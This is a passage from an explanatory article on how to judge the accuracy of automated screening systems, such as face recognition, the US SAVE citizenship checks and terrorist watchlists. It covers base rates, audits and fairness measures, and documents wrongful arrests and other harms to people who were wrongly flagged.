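These findings do not show how often review fails. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74%, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for someone to check. If officers mishandled one in 1,000 of those, there would be about 216 such cases a year, which a report could fairly call a small number.

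Better records would settle the question, but some forces don't keep them. CaraComp lists missing logs among the inspectors' findings, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Britain's data protection regulator had already told forces to improve their record-keeping, training and senior oversight, though it found they met the expected standard in some areas, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

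Pete Fussey, a criminologist who once advised the police on face recognition, told the Guardian that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny and that the report gives examples of investigators who accepted the computer's suggestions without question. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on the technology, welcomed the report for recognising its "exciting possibilities" and said forces remained committed to using it responsibly. The inspectors want a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards, but these would do little to help an officer judge a particular match unless the standards specify what counts as corroboration. A phone record that places the suspect in another town is much more useful than a witness who picks the suspect out after seeing the software's candidate, which adds little for the same reason as the labelled face pairs.

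### Signs that a review is real

Anyone judging a system can start by dividing the reviewers' total hours by the number of flags, which gives the most time they could have spent on each case on average. If that time is too short, they can't have checked the flags properly. In the American student case, ICE took 15 minutes to order the termination of 735 records, or a little over a second for each, so any individual review must have happened earlier. Germany's 41 minutes per case shows only that a proper check was possible.

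The rejection rate is more informative when the software's accuracy is roughly known. If 0.9% of flags are correct before review, reviewers who meet the 90% and 5% standard reject about 94% of them. If they reject only 10%, nearly everyone they confirm is harmless. A low rejection rate can be fine where most flags are correct, as in Western Australia, where 97% of the face alerts were correct. If reviewers reject very different shares of similar flags, they are probably not applying the same criteria.

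A rejection rate doesn't show whether reviewers reject the right people. To test this, an agency can mix known true and false flags into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers. Airports test screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. About 60 planted false flags are enough for a rough test, because a reviewer who confirms none of them probably wrongly confirms fewer than 5% of false flags overall. The planted false flags have to be hard cases that the software really got wrong, or reviewers will look more accurate than they are.

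The reviewer should record at least one piece of evidence that the software did not have, such as a passport photograph, a court's record of how a case ended or a call to the office that issued the alert. An auditor can sample confirmed flags and count how many have such evidence on file. If the file contains only the score, or a sentence that repeats it, the agency should treat the flag as unreviewed.

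Reviewers also need to be able to overrule the computer in practice. The EU court gives their decision precedence over the computer's, but reviewers, like whoever sets the threshold, have more reason to fear a miss than a false positive. Some procedures add to the pressure to confirm flags by making it slower to clear a flag than to confirm one, for example by requiring a supervisor's signature only when the reviewer disagrees with the computer. An outsider can ask to see the forms for clearing and confirming a flag, and ask how often the agency acted against someone a reviewer had cleared.

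## Measuring accuracy once a system is running

Once a system is running and some of its flags have turned out to be right and others wrong, the agency can publish accuracy figures, which can be correct and still mislead. One example is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), a branch of DHS, runs to check people's citizenship. For most of its 40 years, government offices used it to see whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that in 2025 DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, so the targets are noncitizens on the rolls, and a false positive is a citizen whom SAVE flags as a possible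 noncitizen.

USCIS reports an accuracy of 98%. That figure is compatible with the finding by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that at least 12 of the 84 voters flagged in Denton County, Texas, and more than half of the 74 flagged in Boone County, Missouri, were citizens.

### What the 98% measures

If someone claims to be a citizen and the computer search suggests otherwise, USCIS staff check the records by hand. The 98% is the share of these reviews that staff got right in 2025, according to USCIS data given to Congress and reported by The Washington Times (2026). The share was 99% in 2024, and the agency has cut its target from 99% to 97%.

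Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff review 100,000 people, of whom 92,000 are citizens, and make 2,000 mistakes, all of them about citizens.

| | Staff decide "citizen" | Staff decide "noncitizen" |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 90,000 | 2,000 |
| Noncitizens | 0 | 8,000 |

Staff are right about 98,000 of the 100,000 people, or 98%. But 2,000 of the 10,000 people they judge to be noncitizens, or 20%, are citizens. Most of the 98% comes from the 90,000 citizens they correctly pass.

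The 98% may also have little to do with voters. DHS wrote in an October 2025 privacy assessment that a search by Social Security number, the kind states use for voter rolls, "does not allow for a second and third step review", according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*. Four months later, USCIS told PolitiFact that it does check such flags by hand before returning them (Putterman, 2026, *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*). The agency may have changed its procedure in between. If it hasn't, the 98% comes mostly from other searches, such as those for benefit applicants.

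Manual review can't correct every error. USCIS says many of its mistakes involve people who came as children and became citizens automatically when a parent did. Government files may still list them as green card holders, and a reviewer who has only those files will reach the same wrong answer as the computer.

### One in five of whom?

In September 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300. In December the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a study of four jurisdictions for which it had detailed data. Of the people SAVE flagged there, 22% turned out to be citizens, as News From The States reported in *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, wrongly reported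 that SAVE had misidentified "at least one in five American voters" as noncitizens. At that rate, SAVE would have flagged 13 million people.

If the same share applied to all 28,635 flags, about 6,300 of them would be false. Precision would be 78%, and the false positive rate would be about 0.01%, one-tenth of the rate in the example of 10 million people. SAVE would pass about 99.99% of citizens, even though more than one flag in five would be wrong.

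Even the false positive rate depends on which group is measured. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that the errors mainly affect people born abroad, who often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens and may never update the record. If one voter in ten were a naturalised citizen and all 6,300 errors fell on this group, its false positive rate would be about 0.1%, ten times the overall figure, and everyone else's would be zero.

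Missouri's first search was narrower, covering only about 6,000 voters whom the state had some reason to doubt. SAVE flagged 691 people in St. Louis County, but only 133 remained on the list after a revision in January 2026. If the other 558 were all false positives, SAVE wrongly flagged at least 9% of the people Missouri submitted. An agency that reported the 0.01% rate to a state planning a similar search would badly mislead it.

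### Flags that nobody resolves

Denton County could establish the status of only 26 of its 84 flagged voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens. The other 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and staff had registered them by mistake. Confirmed citizens therefore made up 46% of the voters whose status was known and 14% of all flagged voters. If the remaining 58 were also citizens, the share of all flagged voters would be 83%. SAVE's precision in the county, meaning the share of flagged voters who were not citizens, could be anywhere from 17% to 86%.

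The result also depends on how officials record people who don't reply. By NPR's slightly different count, 14 of the 84 people flagged in the county were citizens, 14 had been registered in error, and 56 had their registrations cancelled because the county had no proof of citizenship from them. If Denton counted every cancelled registration as a noncitizen, it could report that 70 of its 84 flags were correct. But one of the 56, Anthony Nel, has a US passport and hadn't yet taken it to the county office. Five others never got the letter, which the post office returned. Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, suspects that most of the flagged people are citizens.

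An error rate based on known outcomes can also rise when officials look harder. In February 2026, data obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune from 97 Texas counties showed that a little over 5% of the flagged voters there had turned out to be citizens. By September, as officials learned more about the same list, counties had confirmed that at least 578 of the 2,724 people flagged across the state were citizens, or 21%, according to *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), published by Democracy Docket, a voting rights outlet that opposes the programme. Texas had sent the names to the counties before comparing them with the records of its driver's licence agency, which keeps copies of citizenship documents. In July the state told counties to reinstate anyone they had removed who had already shown the agency proof of citizenship,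 according to *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026).

The state also referred 117 people for investigation over noncitizen voting, according to *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026). Together with the confirmed citizens, they account for about 700 of the 2,724, so the 21% is a minimum.

Figures for a single county can conflict. SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, which includes Austin. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of them had already proved their citizenship to the licence agency. The county later estimated that between 10% and 21% of the 97 were citizens, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). The Washington Times reported that the agency had verified the citizenship of 65 of them,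 or 67%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

Some offices can report only the flags that proved correct. Polk County, Florida, told PolitiFact that 69 people flagged by SAVE were noncitizens, but it couldn't produce a report showing how many people SAVE had flagged in total or how many were citizens. Those 69 could be almost all of the flags or a small minority.

### Police who don't report watchlist matches

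The US terrorist watchlist is also missing the outcomes of some possible matches. When a police officer checks a driver's name and it resembles an entry on the list, the officer gets a message to call the FBI's Threat Screening Center (formerly the Terrorist Screening Center), which determines whether the driver is the person listed. GAO found that many officers don't call. Of the 21 state, local and tribal police officials it asked, 12 said their officers did not consistently report encounters when they should, The Washington Times (2026) reported in January. GAO thought officers may not have seen the instructions or known what the watchlist was for. It also found that the FBI does not make sure states train police on the list.

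The answers from 12 of the 21 officials are evidence that the problem is common, but they don't show what share of encounters goes unreported. State, local and tribal police account for about 5% of the encounters with listed people that law enforcement agencies report, so their unreported encounters may not change the national total much. These gaps matter more for judging how well the list works in traffic stops.

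Missing reports can also bias the results, because officers may be more likely to skip the call when the driver is obviously someone else. Suppose police receive 1,000 alerts, 600 of them for the listed person. If they report 90% of those and only half of the 400 wrong matches, the center will receive reports of 540 correct matches and 200 wrong ones. It will calculate a precision of 73% when the real figure is 60%.

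The FBI used to have a unit that examined which agencies reported encounters and why others didn't. It closed about five years ago, and the bureau couldn't tell GAO exactly why. The FBI accepted GAO's recommendations to look into the gaps in reporting.

A "confirmed" match shows only that the driver is the person on the list, so an agency can report that it confirmed 60% of its matches without knowing whether it found any terrorists. The German count of measures against air passengers has the same limit.

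### USCIS's defence and the court rulings

USCIS's main defence is that a flag from SAVE was never meant as a finding that someone is a noncitizen. Brian Broderick, head of the division that runs SAVE, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the system verifies citizenship when it can and otherwise leaves the state to decide whether the person belongs on the roll. He acknowledged that SAVE doesn't always have the latest information on people born abroad, but denied that the launch was reckless or untested. His deputy had boasted that the team tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

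An overseer should count errors according to what the people who receive a flag do with it. Broderick says a flag on a citizen means only that the search was inconclusive, which would be a fair defence if everyone treated flags that way. But Missouri told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified the results, and by March DHS had referred more than 20,000 flagged names to its own investigators.

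Researchers at the Bipartisan Policy Center similarly concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. Others think critics exaggerate the problem. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which favours wider use of SAVE, told The Washington Times that she was "pretty happy" with 98% for a government programme. Writing for the Cato Institute, Richer (2026) expects little effect on elections and perhaps a small improvement in the voter rolls (*Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*). The rolls contain few noncitizens. A Utah review of more than two million voters found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*).

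The lawsuits over SAVE are mainly about privacy. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded version, ruling that DHS had broken the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on administrative procedure. Votebeat reported that in July another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement. An appeals court voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's order (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*). On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended the order, so DHS may run the expanded SAVE for now.

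The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order stopped the government from helping states with individual inquiries. These are legal even in the 90 days before a federal election, when states may not remove voters systematically. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had ignored the harm to lawful voters. She thought burdening or disenfranchising even a few of them outweighed the government's interest. The majority's order does not decide whether the overhaul was legal.

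### What an audit can find

An agency can measure precision by picking flags at random and finding out the truth about each. If a share p of a sample of n flags is correct, the true share will usually (about 19 times in 20) be within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Share of flags that are correct | 400 flags checked | 1,600 flags checked | 6,400 flags checked |
|---|---|---|---|
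| 1% | ±1.0 points | ±0.5 points | ±0.2 points |
| 20% | ±3.9 points | ±2.0 points | ±1.0 point |
| 50% | ±4.9 points | ±2.5 points | ±1.2 points |

The total number of flags hardly affects the margin of error unless the sample is a large share of them. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

In the 10-million example, precision is 0.9%, so a random sample of 400 of the 10,090 flags would contain about four targets. That sample is enough to show that almost every flag is false. But the formula is rough when there are so few correct flags, and a more exact calculation gives a range of 0.3% to 2.5% for precision. Auditors couldn't tell whether the agency has to check 40 people or 370 to find each target.

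Checking 400 randomly chosen SAVE flags would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. The published rates instead come from places that happened to investigate their flags and keep records, and those places may not be typical.

Auditors need evidence that the system didn't use, such as a naturalisation certificate, for every person in the sample. If they find 80 citizens and 220 noncitizens among 400 flagged voters but can't establish the status of the other 100, citizens could make up from 20% to 45% of the sample. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range if auditors couldn't establish the status of a quarter of the people in it.

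Missed targets are much harder to measure. Suppose auditors investigate 10,000 random people the system did not flag and find no targets. If 0.03% of unflagged people were targets, the auditors would have had about a 5% chance of finding none. They can therefore be reasonably sure that the true share is below 0.03%, but in a population of 10 million that could still mean up to about 3,000 missed targets.

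The example has only 100 targets, so this audit would be almost useless. A sample of 10,000 would contain no missed targets 99% of the time if the system had caught 90 of them, and about 90% of the time if it had caught none. To be reasonably sure that the system had missed no more than ten, auditors would have to investigate about three million people.

Agencies can learn something about missed targets less expensively by checking whether the system had already flagged targets found by other means. If police learn of 40 targets from informants and the system had already flagged 30 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a plausible range of about 59% to 87%. As with any test on known cases, the result may not hold for other targets.

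Counties could test SAVE in a similar way. Denton's 14 mistaken registrations show that some noncitizens declare their status on the form and staff register them anyway. A county could search its paper forms for all registered voters who declared they were noncitizens and count how many SAVE had flagged. That would measure how often SAVE finds noncitizens who told the truth on the form, but not how often it finds those who lied.

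Agencies also have to repeat their audits when the system changes. Missouri asked USCIS why SAVE had identified a voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 and as a citizen later. An official replied that DHS had gained access to passport data in between. An error rate measured before the change is of little use in judging the later version, and people on an old list benefit from the improved software only if the agency runs their names again.

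### Comparing groups

An overseer will also want to know whether the system treats groups alike, and the answer depends on the measure used. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 10,000 people, with 400 targets in group A and 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 320 | 80 | 70 |
| False positives | 96 | 99 | 21 |
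| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 77% | 45% | 77% |

If both groups have the same error rates, harmless people in each are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag on someone in group B is much less likely to be correct. A stricter threshold for group B makes flags equally reliable for both groups, but harmless people in group A are then almost five times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

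Adjusting group B's threshold cannot remove the conflict. For group B to have both a 1% false positive rate and 77% precision, the system would have to flag 330 targets, but the group has only 100. The system could give both groups the same false positive rate and the same precision by catching fewer of group A's targets. With a 1% false positive rate in both groups and 80% of group B's targets caught, it could catch only about 19% of group A's.

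Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved the general result in 2017. If two groups have different base rates, a system that produces any false positives cannot have the same sensitivity, the same false positive rate and the same precision in both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for systems that give people scores. These results show how both sides could be right in a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

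Somebody therefore has to choose which measure should be equal across groups, preferably before seeing the results. Equal precision matters most to an officer deciding how far to trust a flag. The false positive rate matters more to the harmless people in each group, because it is their chance of being flagged. It is also easier to measure when targets are rare, because the agency doesn't need to know either group's base rate. Measuring precision by group, however, requires investigating the flags.

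Comparing error rates between groups also requires enough errors, and the British face recognition test with seven false alerts probably had too few. If the false positive rate is about 0.1%, a test on 10,000 harmless people from each group will produce about ten false positives per group. Chance could easily make that five or 18, so the test could miss a rate twice as high in one group. With 100,000 people per group, the expected 100 false positives would normally vary only between about 80 and 120, so a doubled rate would be obvious.

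### Figures to ask for

In December 2025 a dozen Democratic secretaries of state complained that USCIS had released no data on how accurately SAVE identifies noncitizens. Anyone overseeing a screening system should ask the agency for:

- the number of people screened and the number flagged over the same period, with each person counted once
- precision in a random sample of at least 400 flags, checked against evidence that the system did not use
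- the share of flags with no known outcome, and precision calculated twice, as if all of those flags were right and as if all were wrong
- separate counts of flags that identified the right person and flags where the suspicion itself proved correct
- the false positive rate for the whole population and for each group likely to differ, such as naturalised citizens, with the number of errors behind each rate
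- at least one estimate of sensitivity, with an account of how the agency found the targets it tested
- the date of every figure, and any change since then to the software, the threshold or the data it searches

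## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

The false positive rate counts each wrongly flagged person once, whether that person loses ten minutes at an airport or three months in jail.

### One error rate, many outcomes

The system in the 10-million example wrongly flags about 10,000 people. The table shows the total time they would lose if the agency did the same thing to all of them.

| What follows the flag | Time each person loses | Total for 10,000 people |
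|---|---|---|
| A few questions and a bag search | 10 minutes | 69 days |
| A missed flight | 1 day | 27 years |
| Lost work | 1 month | 820 years |
| Jail until the case collapses | 83 days | 2,300 years |
| Death | 40 years | 400,000 years |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but the loss in the last row is about two million times the loss in the first. An agency that starts arresting people it would previously only have searched makes its system far more harmful, even if the software stays the same.

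Time lost is only a rough measure of harm. A night in jail and a missed flight each take about a day, but almost everyone would choose the missed flight. One harm can also lead to another, because people in jail can't go to work and may lose their homes without wages.

Delays and searches are the mildest harm and probably the most common. Exclusion is worse and can last for years. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, could not return to the United States after an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly and put her on the no-fly list. Some of the foreign students whose records ICE terminated in 2025 had to stop attending classes. People under covert surveillance may not know about it, so they can't complain. The surveillance also collects more data on them, which makes a coincidental match more likely.

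The most extreme action is an air strike, which leaves the people it kills no chance to appeal. Israeli officers say air strikes followed flags from Lavender, the army's scoring program.

### Banned from the supermarket

Shops run watchlists too. Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, uses Facewatch, which compares shoppers' faces with a database of people accused of shoplifting, aggression or other antisocial behaviour. On 7 November 2026, staff at a branch in Bromley, south-east London, ordered Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer, to leave. Security guards walked her out without explaining why, and the chain banned her from its shops nationwide, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026). She spent several days trying to clear her name. Sainsbury's apologised after ten days and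 offered her a £150 voucher.

The software had flagged somebody else, and a member of staff mistook Indge for that person. Facewatch, which supplies the software, said the same thing had happened to Oleh Sinkevych, whom staff told to leave a branch in Canada Water on 24 October. It said the system had flagged the right person in both cases and the human check had failed. Facewatch has an interest in blaming the shop's staff, but Sainsbury's also attributed Indge's case to human error. Sinkevych thought the software was encouraging staff to "switch off their own judgement".

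A test of the software would count both alerts as correct, so an agency that wants to know how often its system harms the wrong person has to count the people its staff approached.

Two other Sainsbury's customers had similar experiences in 2026. Facewatch told Warren Rajah that he was not in its database, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software*. To find this out, he had to send the company his passport and a photograph, which gave it more of his personal data than it had held before. In August, Sainsbury's suspended the system at one London store after staff publicly ejected Matt Arnold. OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026) attributes that error to the system, but it is an AI-generated summary and therefore weak evidence on whether the software or the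 staff made the mistake.

Other shoppers are harmed because they were wrongly put on a watchlist. In *Woman files legal complaint after facial recognition wrongly blacklisted her* (2025), Big Brother Watch describes how staff at Home Bargains, a discount chain, accused a 62-year-old woman of stealing a 39p pack of paracetamol. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance and supported her complaint, says that the accusation was false and that it put her on a watchlist. Her daughter said her mother was now scared to go shopping alone.

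### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never visited the town.

Dillon sued in June 2026. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in July, gives the fullest account of the case, although it contains allegations, not findings. According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, apparently sent those photographs to other forces instead of the video. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had them run through face recognition software, and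 O'Connell recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

Like a name-matching score, the 93% measures similarity, not the chance that Dillon was the culprit. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the match came from FACES, a police database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs. Even if only one stranger's image in a million scored 93% or more, the database would contain about 38 such images, and the real culprit might not be in it.

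O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon denied everything, said where he lived and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell said he was convinced it was Dillon. When Dillon called his local police to ask about the call, an employee said it sounded like a hoax.

The complaint lists several pieces of evidence that could have cleared him.

| Evidence | What the complaint says police did |
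|---|---|
| The restaurant manager called the suspect a "regular customer" | Left this out of the warrant application and apparently never looked for footage of his earlier visits |
| The suspect seems to have ordered online or by app | Apparently never asked for the account or payment records |
| Plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles from 1 to 3 November | Requested the search, then left out the result |
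| Dillon's scar | Never compared it with the footage |
| The girl had spoken to the man | Never showed her any photographs |

The plate reader data alone is weak evidence, because a driver can miss every camera or borrow a car. The manager's remark was much stronger evidence, since a man who lives 300 miles away is very unlikely to be a regular customer.

Police showed the manager six photographs two months after the incident, and she said she was "100%" sure Dillon was the man. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife on 26 August. He spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get a bond that cost him $1,500. His lawyer cost several thousand dollars more. He could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

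Each agency involved has placed the responsibility elsewhere. The Jacksonville Beach police said only that prosecutors decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose agency ran the search, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to treat the match as probable cause. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* also gives the police's account that the match was not the only ground and that two witnesses picked out Dillon's photograph, though the complaint describes only one.

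### Jalil Richardson's 83 days

Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, spent much longer in jail. In April 2025 a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that a stranger he met in a supermarket car park had sold him a stolen car. According to Atlanta Black Star, he had paid $30,000 and the seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card. Investigators ran surveillance footage through face recognition software. Richardson's wife says an officer told her that her husband was charged because he came back as an "85%" match, Action News Jax reports in *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*.

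Richardson learned about the warrant when he called the police to his home about an unrelated disturbance. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Jacksonville. His lawyer then produced timesheets showing that he had been at work, nearly 400 miles away, when the car changed hands. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his home and his car. He says he also lost custody of two of his children, and his wife said the children were "scattered in different houses".

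The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that face recognition had only suggested a suspect and had not decided the arrest. The buyer then picked Richardson out of a set of photographs, and the buyer's brother did the same on another occasion. Both had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. Prosecutors said the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause.

The witnesses were much better than the one in Dillon's case, who had been busy with her work and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but they were still wrong. Richardson says nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida.

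### Why witnesses repeat the software's mistake

A photo lineup usually places the suspect's picture among pictures of people known to be innocent, whom police choose because they look like the suspect. This works reasonably well if police came to suspect someone for a reason unrelated to looks, such as a phone record, because an innocent suspect then has no special resemblance to the culprit, so a witness has no particular reason to choose that photograph.

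When face recognition flags an innocent person, it does so because he looks like the culprit. If police then put him in a lineup, the other people in it resemble him, so they usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness with an accurate memory may therefore choose him.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face search produces a suspect who has a 10% chance of being guilty, and that witnesses pick the real culprit out of a lineup 70% of the time. If they picked an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification would raise the chance of guilt to 44%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it raises the chance only to 13%. A second witness who chose the same photograph would raise it to 18%, so the suspect would probably still be innocent despite a face match and two eyewitness identifications.

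The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect face match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup. The ACLU notes in its complaint that Detroit and Indiana forbid police to arrest anyone based only on a face match and a photo lineup. The rule is sensible because it makes officers look for evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as Richardson's timesheets, which his employer already had.

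### How long innocent people spend in jail

Each person in the table below was the victim of the same error, a face search that returned the wrong person.

| Person | Place and year of arrest | Time held |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | Florida, 2024 | Overnight |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | About 30 hours |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | 3 days |
| Randal Reid | Georgia, 2022, on a Louisiana warrant | Nearly a week |
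| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | 10 days |
| Jalil Richardson | North Carolina, on a Florida warrant | 83 days |

These differences depend on things such as whether the person can raise bail and how far away the police who want them are, rather than on how accurate the software is. Richardson lived in another state, which should have counted in his favour, but it lengthened his detention because he spent 33 days waiting for Florida to collect him. The larger the database police search, the more likely the lookalike is to live somewhere else. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, was arrested in 2025 on behalf of police in Fargo, North Dakota. She is apparently the grandmother who, according to the OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, spent months in jail.

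Police also jail the wrong person without using face recognition. In 2013 the sheriff's office in Clay County, next to Jacksonville, arrested a teenager called Cody L. Williams for a sex crime. The actual suspect was Cody R. Williams, who had attended the same high school. Cody L. Williams spent a month in jail and later settled for $50,000, or under $2,000 a day, Claims Journal (2014) reported. Reid's settlement, described in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K*, came to roughly $30,000 a day, so the size of a settlement is a poor measure of the harm the error did.

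### Records that outlive the case

It took Dillon almost a year to get the arrest removed from his record. According to his complaint, his mugshot stayed on the Lee County website until a television reporter intervened, and copies remain on private websites. Anyone who searches his name can still find a photograph linking him to an attempt to lure a child. He avoids talking to children in public, and people still approach him to ask about the case.

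A court order to expunge a case doesn't always remove every record of it. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old Jacksonville man, identified only as Nick, whom a deputy wrongly arrested in a child-sex sting. The error cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived.

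*She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that a deputy who arrested the wrong man had relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully. She is not on the "Brady List", the local prosecutors' roster of officers whose credibility in court is doubtful. A spokesman explained that officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or for being arrested, not for mistakes. Officials had no evidence that she had lied, so leaving her off fits the list's purpose. But a defence lawyer who checks the list in a later case will not learn about the wrongful arrest.

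### When the harm falls on the same people

A false positive rate of 0.1% can mean that many people are wrongly flagged once or that a few are wrongly flagged repeatedly. Suppose 10 million harmless people each fly ten times, and the system wrongly flags one trip in 1,000. That makes 100,000 false flags. If the errors fall at random, they hit almost 100,000 different people, and only about 450 of them get more than one. But if the errors occur because some people resemble an entry on a watchlist, the system will flag the same 10,000 people on every trip.

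Most causes of error persist from one check to the next, because a person keeps the same name and face, and usually the same job and neighbourhood. These errors continue until somebody changes the list, the software or the person's record, whereas random errors would soon stop for any one traveller. An agency can find out whether its errors are random or persistent by counting how many different people account for its false flags.

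The authorities twice jailed Ashley Nicole Chiasson, a mother from Louisiana, when they wanted Ashley Odessa Chiasson. In 2014 she spent four weeks in jail in Clay County on theft charges and then another week, in the spring, on a charge of writing bad cheques. The authorities arrested Ashley Odessa only after the mistakes became public, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sheriff Pays $67,000 to Woman for Wrongful Arrest* (2014). A note added to the file after the first mistake could have prevented the second.

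A wrongful arrest can also make further errors more likely. Officers took a DNA sample from Dillon when they booked him, and his photographs apparently remain in the database that produced the match. A Lee County deputy had used a face search to name him as a suspect in a bar altercation in April 2023. The complaint doesn't specify whether that match was wrong, but it shows that face searches have led police to him more than once. If a scoring model counts arrests that never led to a conviction, as Chicago's did, a mistaken arrest raises the person's score.

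### Mass detention in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in western China, police have detained large numbers of people flagged by the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The system combines data from sources such as checkpoints, phones and official records, and sends police the names of people to investigate. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of leaked government documents. According to one of them, a bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

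Officials detained about two-thirds of the people the platform flagged. This figure shows only that officials acted on the flags, because no independent court decided whether these people were dangerous. In another country, the same rate might suggest that the flags were accurate, since reviewers reject most of the flags that most systems produce.

In December 2020, Human Rights Watch published an analysis of a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from the region's Aksu prefecture, all of whom the platform had flagged. The recorded reasons included studying the Quran without state permission and repeatedly switching off a phone. One woman's recorded offence was links to "sensitive countries", because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

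Whether these were false positives depends on whom the platform was meant to find. If it was meant to find people planning violence, most of the recorded grounds are evidence of wrong-judgement errors. If it was meant to find observant Muslims with relatives abroad, it flagged the people it was supposed to flag. The list can't show how often police cleared people the platform had flagged, because it contains only those they detained.

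China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication and "fake news". The Chinese government said the centres taught vocational skills to prevent terrorism, and in December 2019 it announced that all the trainees had "graduated". The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions were arbitrary and might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected that conclusion too.

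### Effects on people who are never flagged

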